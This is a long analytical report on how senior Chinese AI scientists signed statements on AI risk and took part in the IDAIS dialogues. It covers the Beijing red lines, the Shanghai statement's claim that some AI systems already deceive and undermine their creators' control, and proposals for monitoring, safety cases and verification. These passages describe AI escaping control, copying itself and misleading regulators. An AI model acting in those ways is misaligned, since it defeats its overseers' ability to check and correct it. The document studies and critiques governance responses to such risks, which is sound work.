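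| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement on prohibited uses and behaviours by the end of 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met | Signed | Signed | Not reported | Not reported |

A man marked "not reported" may still have signed. The organisers' own lists name the signers of the extinction statement and the red lines call, and the *Science* paper lists its authors. MIRI's memo is the source for Zeng's signature on the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter names Yao as a signer of the superintelligence statement, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names both Yao and Zhang.

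The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* commits its signers to less than the other statements do. It is one 22-word sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It gives no probability or date, and proposes no measures for governments to take. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it and went on building more powerful models. The organisers kept it short to make it easier for experts to admit to worries about the most severe risks.

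TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, counted three signers from China in May 2023: Zhang, Zeng and Xianyuan Zhan, who also works at Tsinghua. The Center for AI Safety lists a fourth, Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, so TechNode either missed him or counted before he signed.

The signers of the pause letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop by themselves. Zeng directs the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, whose *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) found that only 27 per cent of 566 survey respondents in China backed the call. The questionnaire was anonymous and online, and 92 per cent of respondents already knew about giant AI models, so the general public may well have answered differently.

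Signers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want governments to agree on clear, strongly enforced prohibitions by the end of 2026. They don't have to agree on what to prohibit, because the organisers say the campaign endorses no particular red line, though they offer examples such as giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. The French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, lists all four men and includes a comment from Zeng, who wrote that red lines need "unity of knowing and acting, both from human and from AI". The phrase comes from Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty Confucian philosopher who held that people who fail to act on what they know do not really know it. Zeng, who thinks human behaviour is the main obstacle, applies the idea to people as well as machines.

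More people from China signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines than TechNode had counted in 2023. Its individual signatories include Huang Tiejun, Xianyuan Zhan, Brian Tse, Liang Zheng (the vice dean of Xue's institute) and a company founder. Zeng's Beijing institute and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed as organisations.

The strongest demand is in the superintelligence statement, whose signers call for governments to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement doesn't specify how to measure either condition, so the ban could last indefinitely. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes a milder reading from Stuart Russell, who also signed. He says that this is not a ban "in the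 usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Yao and Zhang may have understood it in the same way. Either way, they went much further than the extinction statement, because they asked governments to forbid something that companies are openly trying to build.

Even a signature on a specific demand may not show what someone thinks later. Huang signed the pause letter, Logogram notes, but by mid-2025 he was arguing for speeding up defences instead of slowing AI down, saying that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp.

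Yao and Zhang are also two of the 24 senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which grew out of an agreement among governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Senior advisers review a draft before publication. Xue and Zeng are not among them, though China nominated a member of a separate expert panel. Advising on the report is weaker evidence of belief than signing a letter, because the report summarises research without recommending policy and carries a disclaimer that it need not represent its advisers' views. The senior advisers also include the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic about existential risk from AI.

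### Does a missing name mean disagreement?

A gap in the table could mean that the scientist disagreed, wasn't asked, or never got round to it. Zeng's absence from the *Science* paper is the easiest to interpret. He had spoken of extinction at the Security Council three months before the first version appeared, so he is very unlikely to have stayed away because he thought the danger too far-fetched. He may not have been invited, or he may have objected to one of the proposals.

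We can also infer little from Yao's apparent absence from the extinction statement. By October 2023 he and Zhang had helped to convene the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), and he was an author of the *Science* paper, which explicitly mentions extinction. He may have changed his mind after the statement came out in May, but it is at least as likely that nobody sent it to him or that he preferred a more detailed text. The same goes for Xue, who was also an author of that paper.

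Open letters are in principle a better test, because people can sign them without being invited. The pause letter had a public form, though the Future of Life Institute translated the letter only into French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese. Yao and Zhang had worked in the United States for years and would not have needed a translation. But millions of people who worry about AI have never signed anything about it, and senior academics often avoid petitions.

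There is no evidence that Xue declined to sign the superintelligence statement. It had almost 65,000 signatures within weeks, and the organisers and the press named only a few of the most famous signatories, so he could have signed without being mentioned. If he did decline, his preference for gradual regulation would be an obvious reason.

### Do they speak this way only to foreigners?

Most of these texts are in English, and Western organisations ran most of the campaigns. Zeng and Xue made their most quoted remarks in front of foreign diplomats or an American senator. A suspicious reader might conclude that the four are saying what foreigners want to hear while China builds AI as fast as it can.

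Zeng's record is the hardest to reconcile with this. He was already surveying Chinese respondents about strong AI in 2021, when few people abroad were paying attention. Wasil and Durgin found his remark about ants, and Zhang's about uranium, while searching for material in simplified Chinese with terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They used existing English translations where they could and otherwise made their own. Both men were therefore probably speaking to a Chinese audience.

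There is less evidence for Yao and Xue. Tsinghua has publicised their activities. Most recently, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao and Zhang signed a new joint statement. But that page and the account of the Sanders panel are in English, so they show that the university was happy for foreigners to know about these activities, and they reveal little about what either man tells people in China.

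Other Chinese scientists do say such things at home. The blog Logogram looked at Huang, Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, drawing mostly on Chinese sources. Many of these were speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. The blogger thinks it quite unlikely that such remarks are meant mainly to mislead foreigners. Such a campaign would be incompetent, since its main effect has been on opinion in China. This doesn't prove that Yao or Xue speaks the same way in both languages, but it does mean they would have no need to hide the subject from Chinese colleagues.

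A speech in Chinese isn't proof of sincerity either. Logogram points out that prominent people in China generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party and sometimes repeat a message on instruction. Some may talk about AI safety to join a global class of farsighted visionaries. The author thinks this is more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. Yao and Zhang took up the subject publicly only in 2023, which is fairly recent. But they have kept returning to it for three years and have signed more demanding texts over time, and someone who only wanted the prestige could have stopped after the first.

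Chinese and Western speakers may not mean the same thing by "AI safety". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about the growing Western belief that Chinese views on it are converging with Western ones. The Chinese word *anquan* makes it easy to read too much into an official document. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 Chinese standard that tells companies to be careful with AI that can deceive people or copy itself. It also tells them to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. Both rules come under *anquan*, but only the first concerns losing control of AI. The ambiguity matters less for the four scientists, because the texts they signed explicitly name extinction or loss of human control.

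### Zhang Bo and the case for other priorities

Some people in China thought the warnings were overblown. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reported support for the pause letter from experts in mainland China and Hong Kong, but also complaints from practitioners that the letter sowed fear. It is hard to tell how common such complaints were among senior scientists. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and deliberately left aside the debate over how likely those risks are, while Logogram chose three of the scientists who talk most about safety. Neither approach would have found a professor who dismisses the subject and has never written about it.

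William Wang called the singularity junk science in 2015, but he was then a doctoral student in America. Among senior scientists in China, Zhang Bo comes closest to dissent. He rejects the priorities of people like Yao and Zeng, not the idea that AI is dangerous. Even before ChatGPT, he called the failings of neural networks an immediate worry rather than a long-term one. He meant biased algorithms and deepfakes, fake videos or recordings that criminals were already using for fraud. In 2022 he dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to create weapons.

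His point about present harms is reasonable, but Bengio and colleagues deny that people have to choose between addressing present and future risks. They argue that the two often have similar causes and remedies, so money spent on one helps with the other. A method for explaining a neural network's decisions could reveal bias in a bank's lending software, and might also reveal deception in a much more capable system. This won't always hold, since a law against deepfakes does nothing to stop a system from copying itself onto other servers.

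Zhang Bo's confidence about weapons now looks misplaced. According to the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This doesn't show that the models can provide such help, but the companies had a commercial interest in finding their products harmless. Zhang Bo may have become more cautious, since by 2023 he wanted developers to build thorough evaluations into the design of autonomous systems.

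Zhang Bo's stronger argument is that machines cannot become intelligent if people insist that they obey completely, so people must allow them some freedom and initiative. In the *Science* paper, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue similarly accept that the autonomy that makes AI useful also makes it dangerous. They want governments to be able to halt, until adequate protections are ready, any system that might escape control. Zhang Bo also asked for supervision, but he regarded some loss of control as necessary for building an intelligent machine at all.

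## What did the International Dialogues on AI Safety agree?

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also brought other scientists together to write warnings. In October 2023 they convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) with two Western computer scientists, Stuart Russell and the Canadian Turing laureate Yoshua Bengio. Five meetings have now taken place, and each produced a joint statement. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that began as a project of the Californian research organisation FAR.AI, organises the series.

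Thirteen people with posts in China signed the Beijing statement of March 2024, compared with three or four who signed the extinction statement the year before. The table lists the signers who worked in China and their employers. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists the names for the first three meetings. The fullest list for Shanghai is on an unofficial copy of the organisers' website, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. That copy omits Zhang Ya-Qin from the Venice signers, though FAR.AI includes him, so it may contain other mistakes.

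| Meeting | Yao, Zhang, Xue or Zeng | Other signers working in China |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Yao, Zhang, Zeng | Zhang Hongjiang (Beijing Academy of AI) |
| Beijing, March 2024 | All four | Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan (Beijing Academy of AI); Huang Tiejun (Beijing Academy of AI, Peking University); Yang Yaodong (Peking University); Fu Ying (Tsinghua); Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI); Li Hang (ByteDance); Tian Tian (RealAI); Edward Tian (China Broadband Capital, AsiaInfo) |
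| Venice, September 2024 | All four | Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan (Beijing Academy of AI); Yang Yaodong (Peking University); Fu Ying (Tsinghua); He Tianxing (Tsinghua, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute); Tang Jie (Tsinghua, Zhipu AI); Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao (Shanghai AI Laboratory) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Zhang, Xue | Fu Ying (Tsinghua); Xu Wei, He Tianxing (Tsinghua, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute); Gao Qiqi, Pan Xudong (Fudan University); Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie (Shanghai AI Laboratory); Wei Kai, Hu Naying (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology); Brian Tse (Concordia AI); Tian Tian (RealAI); Zhu Yibo (StepFun) |
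| London, April 2026 | Yao, Zhang | Tsinghua's reports name no others |

Most of these people work at universities or state-backed laboratories. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister who now directs a centre for international security at Tsinghua.

### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first meeting took place from 18 to 20 October at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. FAR.AI organised it with the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's research centre at Berkeley. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) describes the meeting's purpose as laying the groundwork for cooperation to prevent worst-case outcomes, including human extinction.

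The signers wrote that users could easily get round the safety filters on existing models, and that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether. Even a system that worked as its designers intended, they added, could weaken existing institutions or take power away from them. Given all these risks, they believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

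The Chinese version of that sentence is firmer, using *jiang* (将, "will") where the English has "may". This could be a translator's mistake, but scientists who wanted to frighten foreigners and reassure people at home would be unlikely to publish a firmer warning in Chinese. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, posted the Chinese text on its website.

On the eve of the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, the Financial Times reported that Chinese academics had signed a statement calling AI an existential risk. This was almost certainly the Ditchley text, which uses the phrase "existential risk" and includes Yao's signature. The Center for Human-Compatible AI released it on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* mistakenly places the first dialogue at Bletchley Park.

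The signers wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including copies and modified versions of open-source models. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track accidents and require outside audits of developers. Developers would have to tell the authorities in advance how they expected their systems to behave in tests. This could reveal a problem that an ordinary test would miss, because a company that badly mispredicts the results doesn't understand its system, even if the system passes.

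They also proposed red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. That would be feasible for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but much harder for one that thousands of people have downloaded. The signers didn't specify the red lines at Ditchley.

### Beijing's five red lines

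They drew up a list of red lines at the next meeting, which the Safe AI Forum hosted with the Beijing Academy of AI on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens with the possibility of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" from both misuse and loss of control. The signers named five red lines and said the list was incomplete.

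- *Autonomous replication or improvement.* No system should have the ability to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve this and help with it. The rule also covers building a new system of similar or greater ability, so a model couldn't get round the rule by training its own successor.
- *Power seeking.* No system should act to "unduly" increase its power and influence. A system might have good reason to request more computing power for a large job, so somebody has to decide what counts as undue. The signers don't say who.
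- *Assisting weapon development.* No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. "Substantially" leaves room for the modest help that a chemistry textbook also gives.
- *Cyberattacks.* No system should be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A criminal who directs each step and uses AI as a tool would not cross this line.
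- *Deception.* No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. Otherwise regulators could not rely on tests to enforce the other four.

The rules on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability as well as its use, so a regulator can act before any harm is done. But dangerous abilities are often the same as useful ones. A model that programs well enough to repair a company's servers can probably install a copy of itself on one of them. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) suggested that AI might already have crossed some of these lines, or be about to, and raised the question of how long it would take a coding tool such as Devin to replicate or improve itself.

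"Human approval" is also vague. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a paper on AI systems that do AI research, discusses the rule against self-improvement and notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. An engineer who accepts hundreds of model-written changes a day and reads few of them has given explicit approval but has very little control over what the model becomes.

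The scientists suggested enforcing the red lines through trade. Each country would register its most advanced models and adopt rules that met a common standard, and international auditors would check the rules. Countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. This would avoid the need for a world police force, but it would work only if the largest markets took part, including the two countries with the most advanced AI.

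Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, for example with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Nobody knows how to prove this about a large neural network. The signers knew the methods were missing, since they called for developing them before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing a line. They also repeated a demand from Ditchley that developers and government funders put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety.

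The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who signed, found "remarkable agreement" on safety and the red lines, according to Silicon UK. Ord had been writing about extinction for years, and the organisers chose whom to invite, so his remark is better evidence of agreement among the participants than among scientists in general. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that on the second day the participants presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI.

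### Venice: who would enforce the red lines?

The third meeting, in September 2024, was mostly about enforcement. The Safe AI Forum held it in Venice with the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank. The signers' full statement is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), whose title calls AI safety a global public good. They warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that nobody had yet developed the science to prevent either. They proposed three kinds of preparation.

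*Emergency preparedness agreements* would work a little like international plans for epidemics. Each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI accidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on minimum precautions: registering models, reporting incidents, and setting tripwires, which are events or test results that trigger an agreed response. For example, if a laboratory found that its new model had copied itself onto outside computers, it would report this to its own country's authority, which would know whom to contact abroad and what each country had agreed to do next. The signers wanted these arrangements in place regardless of how soon people expected dangerous systems to arrive.

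The *safety assurance framework* would set how much evidence a developer needs before releasing a model. Governments would set early-warning thresholds some way short of the Beijing red lines. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to write a safety case strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The signers thought tests alone would not be enough, because they give only a coarse picture of what a model can do. Governments could also forbid further training until independent experts had approved the safety case.

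Monitoring would continue after release. Automatic checks would confirm that the assumptions in the safety case still held, and would shut a model down if someone used it in conditions its designers had not planned for. The signers also suggested giving AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers have.

If the science needed to control advanced AI doesn't exist yet, no developer can honestly write a convincing safety case for the most advanced systems. Taken literally, the framework would then bar their release until that science existed. The Venice signers don't say this explicitly, but it is close to the condition that Yao and Zhang accepted a year later in the superintelligence statement.

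*Verification research* would address the problem that neither China nor the United States has much reason to believe the other's promises. An American company might claim that its model had passed a safety test, and Chinese regulators would want to check. The company would refuse to hand over the model because it is its main product. Researchers would look for ways to confirm the result without revealing the model, such as independent audits, software that keeps reliable records, or mechanisms built into AI chips. Scientists from several countries would develop these methods together and try to break them, so that each side had grounds to trust them. Governments, charities and companies would pay for this through global funds that would eventually grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research.

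A writer for Futurism complained that the signers said a lot about remedies but were vague about what the risks are and how they might arise. The criticism is fair for the Venice statement, which has a few sentences on the danger and several pages on institutions. The signers could assume that anyone who wanted a list of dangers would read the Beijing statement, but a government that doubts the danger would find little in the Venice statement to change its mind.

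### Shanghai and deception

The Safe AI Forum held the fourth meeting from 22 to 25 July 2025 with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, of which Yao is dean. The scientists who signed the meeting's statement thought that one of the dangers had begun to appear. They wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples and case studies. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on that month's World AI Conference, calls the statement the "Shanghai Consensus".

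Saying that models have a "propensity" to deceive is a stronger claim than saying they can. Much of the evidence by mid-2025 came from experiments in which researchers deliberately made a model's goal conflict with its instructions. These experiments show that models sometimes deceive under pressure. They provide much less evidence about how often models deceive in ordinary use, or whether a model would keep up a deception for long.

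The Shanghai signers asked governments to require safety evaluations, adversarial testing and monitoring before and after release. They also wanted *global verifiable red lines*, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. This demand combined the Beijing and Venice proposals, because a rule that outsiders can't check does little to reassure a rival. The signers also called for AI that is safe by design, meaning that developers build safety in from the start rather than adding it to a finished system. This would help particularly with deception, because if a model can already mislead its testers, using tests to tune an added safety layer may only teach the model to mislead them better.

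After agreeing on the text, the scientists again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

### London and the one-year forecast

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. Its statement is about people who use AI to attack society. Tsinghua AIR published it in both languages on 27 May, in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The statement forecast that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" (criminals, terrorists and lone individuals) would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

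The signers reasoned from what the best AI models could already do. Some did coding work in hours that took expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The skill needed to attack a hospital or a power grid had been scarce, but was becoming available to anyone with access to such a model. The signers thought that some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged, but that urgent action could still keep it from harming whole societies.

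Two months later, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, made a similar prediction. Quartz (2026) reports that its agencies expected offensive abilities comparable to those of the leading models to reach the general public within twelve months. This is plausible because open-source models have tended to trail the best commercial ones by about half a year. But the agencies' prediction isn't fully independent evidence, since they and the scientists were judging the same few models. The forecast may also be hard to check after a year, because "certain state-level capabilities" is vague and an attacker may have an ability without using it.

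The most important demand on cyberattacks was that governments and developers agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before a model's release and, if necessary, a delay. The signers wanted these levels set in a legal agreement because they did not want to depend on voluntary promises alone. During a delay, the developer would give vetted defenders early access to the model so they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had it. The signers also wanted developers to check the identity of people who use the most dangerous capabilities.

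Delay matters most for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Many leading Chinese companies release models this way, so Yao and Zhang were endorsing a restriction that would heavily affect their own country's industry. The signers did not ask for a ban on open-weight releases.

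The signers expected biological attacks to follow the same pattern more slowly. In two years, frontier models had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to beating them at laboratory troubleshooting and writing experimental protocols. There was less evidence about practical work, but as of mid-2025, models could help non-experts with some steps in a laboratory. For open-weight models, the signers recommended removing dangerous biological information from the training data so that attackers would have less to unlock. They admitted that this would slow the spread of the knowledge but not stop it. They also wanted compulsory screening by companies that make DNA to order, which would catch some attackers whichever model they had used.

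The official English version puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Evidently nobody had calculated either set of figures, so they shouldn't be treated as estimates.

### From loss of control to misuse

Between the Ditchley and London statements, the emphasis clearly moved from AI that escapes control towards people who misuse it. The London statement mentions loss of control near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead. The scientists used the word "existential" at Ditchley and in Beijing, but not in the Venice or London statements.

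The change was less steady than this suggests. The Ditchley signers had put misuse first and had already mentioned terrorists. The Shanghai meeting, only nine months before London, was the one most concerned with AI that acts against its makers. The clearest break therefore came between the last two meetings, and it may reflect the subject chosen for London as much as anyone's beliefs. Hacking had also become the most visible danger by then. Misuse is probably also easier for governments to cooperate on, because Washington and Beijing both have reason to fear a terrorist who can switch off a power grid, whatever they think of superintelligence.

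The measures became more practical over the same period. At Ditchley the scientists asked for an international process without describing it, and in Venice they designed institutions. In London they listed tasks that particular agencies could start immediately, such as protecting water systems or screening DNA orders. They also asked for less. The Venice signers wanted an eventual international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause global catastrophe, while the London signers wanted delays that were "not necessarily permanent". The earlier demand for a third of research budgets became a "significant fraction" of spending in Venice and "sustained investment" in London.

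The signers' position on red lines weakened most. At Ditchley, they wanted any system that crossed a red line to be shut down immediately. In Shanghai, they reported that some systems could already undermine their creators' control, which comes close to the Beijing line on deception. In London, they described models that could carry out cyberattacks that had once taken specialists weeks, and models that gave non-experts access to some biological capabilities. Those findings come close to the Beijing lines on cyberattacks and weapons. Yet in the London statement, the signers neither mentioned red lines nor called for any system to be shut down. The Beijing definitions are loose enough that the signers may have judged that no system had quite met them. If so, it would have been useful to say how close the systems were.

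### What does a signature on a consensus text prove?

A group can agree on a joint statement in two obvious ways. Its members can delete every sentence that anyone objects to, in which case each of them probably believes at least everything left in the text. Or they can trade, accepting sentences they doubt in return for others they want, in which case the text may go further than some signers would go alone.

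The known facts about the drafting don't settle which of these happened. In London, the participants "drafted and signed" the statement over three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* says that the participants in Venice spent the first half of the meeting developing the text and then presented it to policy experts and former heads of state. In Beijing, the statement came out of a single day's discussion. Several dozen busy people seem unlikely to have written such detailed texts from scratch in so short a time, so someone may well have brought a draft. Staff of the Safe AI Forum attended the meetings and signed several of the statements, but no public record shows who wrote which sentence.

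Signers Xue, Zeng, Fu and Geoffrey Hinton took part in the Venice meeting remotely, according to the press report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Pioneers Call for Protections Against Catastrophic Risks*. They could still argue over the wording, though probably less than those who spent three days there and could also talk informally.

Attendees could decline to sign, which gives the signatures more weight. More than 20 scientists and governance experts went to Ditchley, but only some signed, according to Zhang's institute. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but he isn't on the available list of signers. Neither case shows disagreement, since an employer's rules can keep someone from signing.

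In the official release from Ditchley, Yao and Zhang's own remarks were milder than the statement they had just signed, which warned of existential risk, and milder than those of their co-conveners, Bengio and Russell. Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research, and Yao stressed the need to work together for the safe progress of AI. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before training a system, and Russell added that those who couldn't do so should not be allowed to build one.

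The gap later narrowed for Yao, who warned in June 2025 that intelligent models will deceive people, a month before he signed a statement on the same subject. Zeng had spoken of extinction at the United Nations three months before Ditchley. Both men had already said on their own something that the joint text agrees with, so there is little reason to think they signed only for the sake of consensus. Xue is harder to judge because, although he signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, in his own remarks he returns to cooperation between governments, the part of the Venice statement closest to his field. His signature shows that he accepts the possibility of catastrophe as a reason to cooperate, but it is unclear how likely he thinks catastrophe is.

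### Scientists as go-betweens

The Beijing signers compared their task to that of the Cold War, when, they wrote, scientists and governments had cooperated to help avert nuclear catastrophe. The usual model for such cooperation is the Pugwash Conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war, and two years later scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. According to Noema's article on the Venice meeting, the conferences contributed to arms control, including the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The article presents IDAIS as a similarly urgent exchange between rivals. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, so the article is partly an organiser's view of its own event.

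The argument for such meetings is that scientists can discuss things that diplomats can't. A diplomat who suggests a limit on AI training may be making a concession on their country's behalf, but a professor's suggestion doesn't commit a government, so officials on both sides can wait to see how it is received. Scientists also share a technical vocabulary, which helps them discuss questions such as whether a model can copy itself. They may also have different priorities from governments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, an account of official meetings in 2026, reports that governments were the only group in one large consultation to put capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI) first. Most of the other groups put safety first.

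A commenter on Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* doubted the nuclear precedent, arguing that the great powers cooperated on nuclear matters to keep their monopoly and that the scientists' appeals had little to do with it. If that is right, the London statement has better prospects than the Beijing one. Great powers tend to agree on keeping state-level weapons away from everyone else, but a red line on self-improvement would restrain the powers themselves.

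In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Tsinghua scholar Dong Ting writes that Cold War rivals could agree to arms control before they trusted each other, because seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections let each side check on the other. If so, the verification research proposed in Venice would matter more than meetings that build goodwill. But AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so scientists who want to imitate arms control must first invent most of the monitoring tools.

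AI also differs from Cold War nuclear weapons in who controls the technology. Governments owned the bombs, so a scientist who persuaded a government had reached the people in charge, but private companies build most frontier AI. A few company researchers and founders signed the first four statements, including Sam Bowman of Anthropic and the people from Chinese companies in the table. The available lists include no one from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

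After the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a credible source for their policies and regulations. He named no specific policy, and as one of the conveners he had an interest in believing the statements were influential.

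## Did academic ties do the work that community networks did in the West?

Senior Chinese scientists may have learned of the arguments about AI risk through colleagues and universities, whereas many people in the West encountered them through forums and local groups. Yao, Zhang and Xue had all studied and worked in the United States. Their university, Tsinghua, ran a joint institute with the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell teaches at Berkeley, and his Center for Human-Compatible AI was a partner in the first dialogue.

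Each link in this apparent chain of influence needs checking. An academic tie can help explain a scientist's warnings only if it came before them and related to the risks of AI. Two professors who worked at Berkeley in different decades, for example, may have nothing else in common.

### American careers

Yao had the longest American career. He returned to China in 2004 after almost 40 years in the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad*. His Tsinghua University CV lists doctorates in physics from Harvard and in computer science from Illinois, and posts at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton. He was at Berkeley only from September 1981 to September 1982.

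Russell was not yet at Berkeley, where he now works (SCAI, *Stuart RUSSELL*, 2025). He joined after finishing his doctorate at Stanford in 1986. Yao was a professor at Stanford until June of that year, so the two could have met there, though there is no evidence that they did. In any case, Russell became known for his warnings about advanced AI only decades later.

Yao's work in cryptography, with its attention to cheating, may have mattered more than the people he met in America. In 1993, for example, he and three colleagues published "Towards Uncheatable Benchmarks". But he published such work for decades without publicly warning about AI. In May 2019 he said AI would change the world within 10 or 20 years, called this a very good opportunity, and urged China to "take a step ahead of others".

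Zhang and Xue also earned doctorates in America around 1990, nearly two decades before LessWrong opened. Zhang studied electrical engineering at George Washington University, and Xue studied engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. Xue's programme is known for the study of technological risk, which may have made him readier to take an unlikely disaster seriously, but that is a guess.

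Chinese scientists also did not need an American career to start working on AI risk. Zeng and Huang Tiejun made their careers in Beijing, and both were working on the dangers of strong AI before Yao or Zhang spoke publicly about them. The years abroad probably helped Yao and Zhang more later, since scientists who know American universities and speak fluent English can more easily convene a meeting with Russell and Bengio.

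### Russell's place at Tsinghua

The connection between Yao and Russell is much easier to trace in Beijing than in California. Tsinghua University's *Academic Committee* lists Russell as a member of the academic committee of Xue's governance institute, alongside Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Bo and Gao Wen, one of the senior names on the 2021 Peking University article. The university's profile *Stuart Russell* also lists him among the institute's chief scientists. Neither page gives the date he joined, so membership alone can't show that he knew the others before 2023.

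A video forum during the covid pandemic provides better evidence. Tsinghua University's *World Peace Forum Special Video Conference Holds Sub-Forum* lists keynote speakers including Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Russell and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter. Xue and Zhang thus spoke at the same event as two of the best-known Western writers on AI risk, almost certainly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But the topic was AI after the pandemic, so the speeches may well not have mentioned extinction.

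Xue had ample opportunity to hear foreign arguments about AI outside effective altruist groups. His institute sought out foreign scholars from its first year. It held its first international forum in December 2020, with support from the UN Development Programme, according to Tsinghua University. A year later, China Daily described the American ethicist Wendell Wallach as an academic member of the institute. Xue also runs Schwarzman College, where about 80 per cent of students come from outside China, as Singer and colleagues note.

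Yao and Russell publicly discussed AI safety and alignment at a conference in Beijing on 10 June 2023. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) reports Russell's warning that technology companies were competing without restraint and had said they would keep building more powerful systems whatever the risk. He said humans could lose control of their future, as gorillas had lost control of theirs to humans.

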